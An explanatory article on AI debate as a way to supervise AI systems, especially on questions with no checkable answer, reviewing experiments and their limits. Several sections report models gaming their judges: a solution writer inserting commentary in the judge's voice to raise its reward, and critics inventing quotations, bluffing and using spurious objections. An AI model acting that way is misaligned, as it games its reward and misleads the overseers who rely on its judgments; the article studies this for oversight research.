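# AI debate on questions with no checkable answer

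## How AI debate works and which questions cannot be checked

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

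Debate is meant to address a weakness of ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, the model learns to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are. An opposing AI rewarded for exposing errors might help, because the rater no longer has to find them alone.

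Researchers most want to use debate on questions where nobody knows the right answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, name open-ended research and trade-offs between values among such tasks, and say that a developer would simply train on correct labels if they existed. (RLAIF is the variant of training in which an AI model does the rating.) But the features that should keep a debate honest all require a judge who can check something, so how useful debate can be depends on the kind of question being debated.

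### The rules of the game

Both debaters see the question and any accompanying material, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains whatever the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but they worried that two debaters with a shared reward could settle on a consistent set of lies, since nobody can define honesty for the machines in advance.

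These rules don't force a debater to lie, because debaters pick their own answers and may pick the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer to test whether the judge notices.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate should end when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor guide to when to stop, since the judge could have felt certain of Bali after Bob's first answer and then of Alaska after Alice's objection.

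All the possible points and replies about beaches, prices and jet lag form an enormous tree, and one debate follows a single branch. If the debaters are strong, that branch is still evidence about the rest of the tree. Alice will have chosen the objection most likely to succeed, so if Bob can answer it, her other objections would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go can't follow the moves but can understand the final score, which is some evidence of who plays better.

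During training, both debaters are normally copies of one model, and the judge's verdicts determine its reward. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one copy writes a solution to a mathematics problem and the other writes a critique of it. A weaker model then judges the pair eight times. If six of the eight votes favor the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. After training, a developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

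The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to support one false statement with others, each of which must fit whatever the judge already knows or can find out. The opponent needs to find only one that does not fit. If the claim holds, debaters that train long enough against capable opponents should reach an equilibrium in which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither gains by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues called the claim an empirical question for each setting. They worried, among other things, about a judge who already believes the lie and will not give it up.

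They also wanted debaters to be able to say that a question is too hard. A debater may admit ignorance and win if it can defend the admission against an opponent who insists that the question has an answer. If admitting ignorance always wins, debate produces no answers, but that failure is easy to see. If a debater answers when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent cannot show this, the failure may go undetected.

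### Consultancy, or debate without the opponent

Researchers test whether having an opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues back. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using both human and AI experts. The judge sees two possible answers, one of them correct, and talks to a consultant who defends one picked at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge may ask questions and decides when to stop. The consultant gets twice as much space as each debater, so both formats have the same amount of argument per round.

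Michael and colleagues chose the fifty-fifty split to represent a worst case of training from human feedback, in which an expert argues for a falsehood as readily as for the truth. A real assistant may well be right more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat this kind of consultancy on every task they tried, but they warned that the split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They also tested open consultancy, which is closer to daily life because the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already the judge in a consultancy.

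### What the judge can hold on to

Three safeguards give the judge more to rely on than the debaters' word. One is that the judge can check facts, such as the processing time for an expedited passport. A debater who expects this check has little reason to make up a fact.

A debater can cite a source, ideally with a verified quote, which is a passage that software has confirmed appears word for word in the source. The judge then does not have to trust the debater about what the source contains.

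The debaters can narrow the dispute step by step until it depends on one small claim, called the end claim, that the judge can decide, so the judge does not have to master the larger argument.

Irving and colleagues built a very simple version of debate as a game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge never sees, and argue about which it is. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. In one example, Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for the dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanations left. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins. The honest player usually won in informal play, which was possible because neither player can fake a pixel.

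Debate fails when the judge has no way to check any of the debaters' claims. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that is never revealed to the judge. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on testing debate with human participants, both debaters have seen the coin. If Alice truthfully says heads and Bob says tails, Bob can match every detail she gives with an equally vivid one about the other side. The judge can only guess, and any leaning will be toward the better storyteller. When the judge guesses, honesty and lying each win half the time, so a reward that depends on the verdict gives neither debater a reason to tell the truth.

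The question about the hidden coin has a definite answer, and both debaters know it, but the judge has no evidence that doesn't depend on the debaters' word. Most real questions come with some independent evidence. Someone judging a debate about future sea levels, for example, can look up decades of tide-gauge readings. But those readings are about the past, and the debaters disagree about what follows from them. On that point, the judge may have little more to go on than the debaters' word, as with the coin.

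### Four kinds of uncheckable question

A question is uncheckable if no answer key for it, no record of the correct answer, exists when the judge must give a verdict.

Some answers arrive too late for a judge to use. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of forecasting the chance that Argentina would win the 2026 World Cup. The result was unavailable in 2023 but can be looked up now. A forecast like this is uncheckable only until a certain date, but a judge may have to decide before then. The wait can also be longer than the lives of everyone involved. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on forecasting questions that never resolve, includes the question of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century.

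Waiting may never produce a clear answer to a question about distant or counterfactual consequences. Karger and colleagues discuss whether a mask mandate would reduce deaths from COVID-19. A government either imposes the mandate or doesn't, and nobody can observe the death toll under the other choice. Asking for one forecast if the mandate is imposed and another if it isn't does not help much. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster could sincerely predict more deaths if the mandate is imposed while believing that it saves lives. Fluri and colleagues describe a similar problem in court, where nobody can find out whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended if released. The problem is worse for distant consequences, because many other causes will have affected them by the time they occur.

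Value questions lack an answer key for a different reason. Two people may agree on how likely a suspect is to reoffend and still disagree about whether it is fair to hold him, because they weigh his liberty and the public's safety differently, and no further measurement would settle the disagreement. One can still define a right answer as roughly the one a person would give after full information and unlimited thought, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adopts that idea but predicts that individuals and cultures would still disagree in reflective equilibrium.

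The remaining questions call for expert judgment without clear criteria. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent people may disagree about whether an output is good. The paper's examples of fuzzy tasks include deciding what a research paper implies.

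A question is fuzzy when it is hard to write down exactly what makes an answer correct. Fuzziness alone is fairly harmless. Whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy question, but people recognize a bus without trouble. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of eminent physicists in 1880 would very likely have ruled for the aether, and adding more physicists would have made the majority look more secure. Adding judges tends to cancel out independent mistakes, but not mistakes that the judges share.

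These kinds of question can overlap. The aether dispute was eventually settled, so for people in 1880 it was also a question whose answer came too late.

### Questions that are only hard or contested

Many questions that look uncheckable can be checked. In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges had to answer questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. They could not do this alone, but the answers were in the text, and the experimenters had chosen questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. In other cases the judge lacks skill. A novice cannot tell whether a move in Go is good, but can count the result after two strong programs play out the position. Irving and colleagues designed debate for such gaps in a judge's knowledge or skill.

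People can disagree about a question that the record settles, so disagreement does not show that a question is uncheckable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built debates around ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and designed the experiment so that roughly half the judges began on the wrong side. A judge might start out believing, for instance, that supersonic aircraft have never existed, although Concorde carried paying passengers for more than two decades. People can also agree on an answer that nobody has checked, as physicists in 1880 did on some questions.

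A rough test is whether a judge with unlimited time, every existing document and the best experts on call could settle the question today. If so, the question is merely hard or contested. It is uncheckable if the judge would still have to wait, guess what would have happened under different circumstances, choose between values, or rely on a judgment that other well-informed people would dispute.

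### Should the city build a sea wall?

Policy questions usually mix these kinds. Suppose a coastal city must decide this year whether to build a sea wall now or wait until 2040. Alice argues for building, Bob argues for waiting, and the city council is the judge. The city and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the dispute | Alice: build now | Bob: wait until 2040 | What could settle it |
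|---|---|---|---|
| Cited cost | The engineers' report prices the wall at $400 million | The same report prices repairs that would last until 2040 at $60 million | The text of the report, today |
| Sea-level forecast | The sea at the harbor will rise at least 20 centimeters by 2050 | It will rise less than that | The tide gauge, in 2050 |
| Damage estimate for 2100 | Building now will have prevented $2 billion of flood damage by 2100 | It will have prevented far less | Nothing cleanly, because the city lives through only one of the two histories |
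| Present against future residents | People alive now should pay to protect those who come after | Poor residents need the money today | No agreed standard |

The council can look up only the cost, and a verified quote establishes only what the engineers estimated, which may differ from what the wall ends up costing. Tide gauge readings will show which of the two sea-level forecasts was better, but not until ten years after Bob's own deadline. In 2100 the residents will know what floods have cost them, but not what floods would have cost them if the council had chosen otherwise. Alice's damage figure may also depend on fuzzy expert judgment. If she took it from a study of a different harbor, two competent engineers could disagree about how far that study applies to this one.

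The council needs a view on all four parts, but a debate follows only one line of argument, so Alice and Bob compete over which line it follows as well as who wins. Alice could win the exchange about cost with a single quotation, and the council would still know no more about what today's taxpayers owe the residents of 2100.

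## Why debate experiments use questions with hidden answer keys

To test whether debate works, researchers count how often the debater with the right answer wins, so they need to know which answer is right. Nobody knows this for the questions on which people most want to use debate. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell described this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Developers would use debate where no other source of truth exists, because anyone who had such a source would train a model on it directly.

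Irving and Askell proposed starting with simple questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, then working up to complex questions that involve values. Most researchers have kept to questions with known answers. When Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate experiments in 2026, they named only one that used subjective questions. It measured how persuasive the debaters were, because the questions had no right answers.

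### What a test question needs

Irving and Askell listed nine properties that they wanted in a test task. One is that the experimenters know the true answer, which rules out any question without an answer key. They also accepted an answer that experts agree on as "approximate truth." In one informal trial, two debaters argued about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problem, are probably equal. An ordinary algorithm can solve problems in P quickly, while a fast algorithm for problems in BPP may make random choices and have a small chance of error. Nobody had proved the answer, so the key was what specialists believed. The layperson who judged the debate misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell could count this as a failure only because they trusted the specialists.

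Trusting experts is risky on questions where they share a mistake. An experimenter who ran debates about the luminiferous aether in 1880 would have treated the aether's defenders as the honest debaters and scored every judge who believed them as correct.

The false answer in a debate experiment has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins too easily for the result to be interesting. Uncheckable questions have many plausible answers, but an experimenter has to know which one is false to assign it to the dishonest debater. In the sea wall dispute, nobody can tell today whether Alice or Bob is defending the false forecast for 2050.

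Debaters also have to know more than the judge, or the judge could answer the question without them. Alice and Bob may know far more oceanography than the city council and still not know how the sea will change. When they argue about what today's taxpayers owe the residents of 2100, it is unclear what it would mean for them to know more than the council.

Finally, the judge needs some facts to check, which the hidden coin did not provide. The sea wall dispute does provide them, because the council can read the engineers' report. But a question can involve many checkable facts and still have no checkable answer.

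Irving and Askell also wanted realistic tasks, such as ethical questions, but they listed realism only as an ideal and expected to begin with artificial tasks. They also saw that a partial answer key may be enough for a narrower test. Nobody knows whether a given job applicant deserves a call back, but most people agree that the decision should not depend on whether the name on the résumé sounds white or African American. An experimenter could test whether debate removes the effect of the name, but the test would not show whether the judges chose the right applicants.

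### Sandwiching

Experimenters also have to imitate a situation they cannot yet fully set up, in which people supervise an AI system that is better than any of them at the task. The usual design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues formalized in 2022. It uses an AI model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts work on a task with the model's help, using debate or another supervision method, and the experimenters compare the results with the experts' answers. The method has worked if the non-experts come close to the experts.

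Most debate experiments use cheaper substitutes for experts and non-experts. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues replaced the experts with the answers that came with existing datasets, and the non-experts with weaker AI models. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes reading experiments in which the expert has read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the non-expert, a judge, has not. Carro and colleagues concede that every current set-up, including their own, is an imperfect stand-in for supervising superhuman AI.

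On an uncheckable question, a sandwiching experiment has no experts who can check the non-experts' answers. An oceanographer can give a better-informed opinion about 2050 than a city councillor can, but an experimenter cannot use that opinion to mark the council's verdict right or wrong.

### Judge accuracy and agent score difference

The simplest measure of a debate experiment is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the key. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI model tells it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, so this judge would score above 90 percent. But the judge would provide no oversight, because it would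 believe the model just as readily if the model lied.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

*p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI system has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29, which means the judge favors the truthful system. A gullible judge who believes both with probability 1 scores zero.

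In a debate where both sides speak at the same time, the transcript is the same whichever answer a debater is assigned, because the opponent defends the other. The agent score difference then gives the same information as the judge's accuracy. The two measures give different information in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. In a small trial with 100 questions and one judge model, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tested, while consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without help.

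Calculating the agent score difference requires an answer key, just as calculating accuracy does. Suppose the council gives "build now" a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for building, and "wait" a probability of 0.6 after hearing the case for waiting. The agent score difference is 0.29 if building is the right answer and −0.29 if waiting is. Without a key, the experimenter can tell that the case for building was more persuasive, but not whether the honest side benefited. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods which score well on their benchmark may do so only in domains where ground truth exists.

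### When nothing is hidden from the judge

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues showed that the results of debate depend heavily on what the judge lacks. They turned nine existing tests into two-choice questions and drew 128 questions from each. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from weaker models to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three of the tests, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, but they could quote from it. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

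Judges who could not read the article did better after a debate than on their own, though not as well as judges who read it. When the judge could see everything, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. The models tested are now old, but this difference matters for uncheckable questions. When the answer is in an article, debate can help by showing the judge the right lines. No article contains the answer to a question such as how high the sea will be in 2050, so the less encouraging tests, in which the judge saw everything, are the closer comparison.

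Newer experiments without hidden text have had more varied results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a version in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by roughly 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

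Most of the improvement came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through it. In the pairings where debate did not help, judges checked much less after hearing from a critic and tended to summarize the objection as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a developer should find out in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at identifying right solutions and whether the judge will check what the critic says. Comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's requires an answer key. They call transfer to fuzzier domains "a hypothesis warranting further work, not a finding."

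Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found that ordinary debate did badly on expert-level exam questions. Judges were right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing between two answers. Their accuracy was 62.1 percent when the two AI systems worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. The researchers assumed that both systems were trying to find the truth, so the result does not show what happens when one is trying to mislead. They also used the answer key to choose cases, concentrating on questions where the systems disagreed and at least one was right, which nobody can confirm when a question has no checkable answer.

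### Contested claims with settled answers

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Thirty-four people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics judged claims true or false before and after reading and taking part in three rounds of argument with AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies.

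Much of the difference came from people who had been right to begin with. Among participants with mainstream views, consultancies turned a correct judgment into an incorrect one in 22.9 percent of sessions, compared with 8.6 percent for debates. This is some evidence that an opponent protects a judge from a persuasive falsehood. Skeptics also improved after debates, from 62.0 to 69.0 percent, but they improved after consultancies too, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for them.

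These claims were contested but checkable, and experts had already labeled them by checking them against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues then filtered the claims with an AI model and selected 121 by hand. The filter kept only claims that reliable sources could verify and whose truth was unlikely to change over time. A claim about how well cloth filters particles can pass this test, but one about how many deaths a mask mandate would have prevented probably can't, even though people argue about both equally heatedly. The researchers also ran debates about climate change, with only AI judges, using claims from another fact-checked collection.

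Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects for their October 2026 study, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They took true statements from specialist sources such as NASA and wrote a plausible false statement for each. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

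The gain is less impressive than it looks. Participants began below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the design included many people with false beliefs, and they finished less than eight points above it. The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments. The debaters had not been trained to win debates, and the authors say their results describe average cases better than worst cases.

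One of the five experiments tested whether what people learn in a debate carries over to another question. After reading a debate, participants answered a question about a different point within the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s might have to say what kind of flight ended in an accident in 2000. Accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Carro and colleagues read it as a sign of transfer because accuracy after the debate was nearly the same as in the main experiment. But the interval around that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is unclear whether there was any transfer. Even a clear success would have shown only that correcting a belief helps people answer other questions on the same topic.

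The same debates did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt false general beliefs, its accuracy was 13.1 percent before the debate and 8.1 percent after.

Carro and colleagues didn't use politically polarized questions because subjective questions would have let them measure whether a debate changed people's minds, but not whether it improved their judgment. They consider such questions important and plan to study them separately with different measures.

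### Training debaters on mathematics

None of these experiments trained models to win debates. Training against a judge may make a model better at finding errors or better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported an early success on questions about stories. More recent studies have also relied on tasks with verifiable answers. In *When Debate Fails*, for example, Guan and Hou trained debaters on long-text reasoning problems.

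In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most extensive test so far, the experiment described earlier in which a writer and a critic compete before a weaker judge. The problems were like those in mathematics competitions. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in this training. Instead, they used them to measure how often the solutions were right and how well the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

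A comparison model faced the judge without a critic during training and learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. It began inserting commentary in the judge's voice, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did this in almost every answer. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and the solutions stayed near their best level. At its peak, the debate-trained model solved 74.7 percent of new problems, compared with 72.6 percent for the model without a critic. A third model, rewarded directly for correct answers, reached 77.3 percent. Debate closed about 45 percent of that gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small in absolute terms, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse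 during training, since a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

They got this result only after limiting the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that accuracy then collapsed. With limits of up to 150 words, training was stable, but the critic still used bold type and capital letters and declared that solutions contained irrefutable flaws. The limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. The team believes debate training probably teaches players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Other researchers, working at the same time with easier mathematics problems, found that solutions improved but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious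 objections.

Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to domains without verifiable ground truth. They expect that an AI judge may find it much harder in those domains to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

The table compares the main experiments. In every one of them, somebody other than the judge already had the answers.

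| Study | Task | Origin of the key | What the judge lacked, besides the key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Nine sets of two-choice questions | Existing datasets | An article, in three of the nine sets | Clear gain over the unaided judge only where the article was hidden |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Existing dataset | A calculator, which some of the AI debaters had | Debate rewarded honesty more than the alternatives |
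| Rahman and colleagues | 121 claims about COVID-19 | Experts' checks against journal articles | The reference sources supplied to the debaters | 63.2% to 70.1% with debate; 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming problems and logic puzzles | Program tests and target solutions | No part of the task, only ability | Gains in three of five pairings of models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert-level exam questions | Existing benchmarks | No part of the task, only ability | 49.2% with debate; 62.1% with collaboration |
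| Carro and colleagues | Statements about ten technologies | The authors, from specialist sources | Background knowledge | 41.3% to 57.6% for human judges with debate |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Competition-style mathematics | Reference answers | No part of the task, only ability | Peak of 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, 77.3% with true answers as the reward |

### Do these results carry over to uncheckable questions?

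There is a reasonable case that the results of these experiments carry over to questions with no answer key. The judges never saw the key, and in the mathematics experiment it played no part in the reward for debate, so the training would have run the same way without it. The key only let the researchers see what was happening. If so, debate may already work on some uncheckable questions, although we can't confirm it.

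The mathematics result also concerns a problem that matters for fuzzy tasks, which is how to keep the judge reliable over a long training run. A developer who trains a model on such tasks has no accuracy figure to watch, and would not notice if the model stopped improving at the task and started improving at persuasion. The critic in the mathematics experiment had no hidden document to quote from, so it must have helped in some way other than passing on secret information.

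The weakness in this argument is that questions with answer keys differ from uncheckable ones in more than what the experimenter knows. Experimenters chose these tasks because something could settle them, and whatever settles a question for the experimenter usually gives an honest debater evidence to cite. In most of these tasks, it is the debater's best evidence, and an uncheckable question would not provide it. A mathematics problem has a reference answer because anyone competent can follow the steps to it, so a critic can point to the step that fails. A program has a key because it passes or fails its tests, and a critic can describe an input that makes it fail. Experts could label the claims about masks because there were journal articles, which the debaters then cited.

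The need for an answer key can change what a question tests. Nobody can yet check a judge's forecast of how many working quantum computers there will be in 2030, so one item in the dataset of Carro and colleagues instead asked participants what the consulting firm McKinsey & Company had estimated. The key is the firm's published estimate. But a judge who answers correctly has learned what McKinsey expects, and may be no better at judging whether McKinsey is right.

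The researchers also relied on the key in the mathematics experiment, even though it was not part of the reward. Kenton and colleagues tried several versions of debate, including one that allowed draws and one in which the critic did not learn alongside the writer, and found that these did no better than having no critic. They needed accuracy figures, and therefore the key, to find this out. The key's role is less obvious in the case of the word limit, because anyone could have seen without a key that the critic was winning almost every debate. But a critic may win because the solutions are bad or because it has learned to fool the judge, and the researchers needed the answers to tell which was happening. A team training on policy advice would see the same wins and have to guess at the cause.

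A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives a hint of what happens as checking gets harder. Their ordinary judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. They weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably could not work the problems out. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the writer of misreading the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. When the writer could reply, accuracy rose close to the level the ordinary judge had reached with a single critique. But the judge seems to have recovered because the reply directed it back to the mathematical details, and a dispute about what one generation owes another may have no such details.

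In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggested that judges above some threshold of ability can use the debaters' arguments to correct their own mistakes, but that debaters learn to exploit the mistakes of judges below it. They called this an intuition and warned that the threshold may differ widely from question to question. If they are right, the same person could judge debates about program code well enough but debates about fairness poorly, and experiments on code alone would not reveal this. They considered it necessary to test whether the ability to judge carries over between domains before anyone trusts debate on questions with no independent source of truth, but none of the experiments above does so.

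The evidence probably carries over in part to uncheckable questions, because answers to them often contain checkable mistakes. If Alice's estimate of the flood damage in 2100 depends on an arithmetic error or misquotes the study of another harbor, Bob can show this to the council, and the experiments give some reason to expect that hearing him will help the council. They give little reason to expect that debate will help when two competent estimates still disagree after such errors are removed.

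### Two substitutes for a missing key

Researchers could learn more from questions that are fuzzy in the relevant way but have a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, propose two kinds.

Debate experiments could use tasks that experts in a field can judge easily and other people cannot. A structural engineer might see at once that a study of one harbor is weak evidence about another, while members of a city council could not tell. Experimenters would run debates in front of lay judges and use the engineer's opinion as the answer key. This would apply sandwiching to matters of judgment instead of stories and exam questions. It would test whether debate can convey an expert's sense of what matters, which no multiple-choice test of facts measures.

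The method depends on experts who can judge the task reliably. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and experts who share those flaws cannot supply a reliable answer key. If debate led lay judges to a better answer than the experts', the experimenters would record it as a mistake. The method is even less useful for questions about values. An ethicist knows more arguments about duties to future people than a councillor does, but most people would not accept the ethicist's conclusion as the correct answer by which to judge their own.

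The other kind consists of research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The debaters would argue about a research problem as it stood before the result was known, for example about whether a line of work was worth pursuing or what an early experiment implied. The experimenters would know the outcome, so the key would come from outside the debate. Because the judge may have no decisive fact to check during the debate, this comes closer than any of the experiments above to testing questions that have a key but whose answers the honest debater can't prove. It could also catch errors that a whole field shares. A model trained only on texts from before 1887 could debate the aether, and the experimenters would grade the judges against what physicists learned later rather than what experts believed at the time.

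Each new model has a later cutoff, which leaves less finished research to test it on. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, but those are also less persuasive debaters. A more serious problem is that finished research is a biased sample. It contains problems that somebody finished, usually within a few years and with a result clear enough to report. It omits questions that researchers abandoned or that need a century of observation. It also omits questions about what would have happened under a different policy, unless a good experiment answered them. Some published results are also wrong, particularly in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, and the answer key would include those errors.

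Kenton and colleagues have suggested using a more powerful AI judge, which takes no part in the training, as another stand-in for the truth on fuzzy tasks. Experimenters could train a small model with a small judge, then ask the larger judge whether the answers had really improved. This would be cheap and would work on any question, including one about values. But it would measure only agreement with the larger model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems with similar training data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, so a larger judge may approve of an answer for the same bad reason as the smaller one.

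## Fact checks and citations

In experiments with human judges, debate has worked best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not read. A citation does much less to settle a question about the future or about values.

### Debates about a story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories and to judge one another's debates. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and only the debaters could read them. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Software highlighted the quotes in yellow so the judge could tell the story's words from the debater's.

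After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue, which lost them a few points. Judges were not tested separately without help, but they knew little at the start, since in 91 percent of debates their first estimate was between 45 and 55 percent. They chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. In debates, they saw an average of only 3.5 percent of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated quotes.

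In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters. Their main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Software checked each quotation against the story and labeled it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

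| Study and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | 84% | 74% | Not measured; first estimates near 50% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

As the AI systems became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Supporters of debate hope for this result, since stronger models will also be more persuasive.

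Khan and colleagues also measured how much the quotes contributed by showing AI judges the arguments without quotes, the quotes without arguments, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best with quotes alone, since any free text gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. This comparison removed the quotes altogether, so it does not show what would happen if debaters kept quoting and only the verified label disappeared. The researchers expected that without verified evidence a debater could invent another story in which the wrong answer was right. Even with the label, AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite their instructions.

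### Why quoting works so well for stories

The experimenters chose questions whose answers were nearly always in the stories. Because the stories are fiction, there is also no doubt about the source. If a story describes the captain as an impostor, he is one. A debater with the right answer mostly has to find the passage that supports it.

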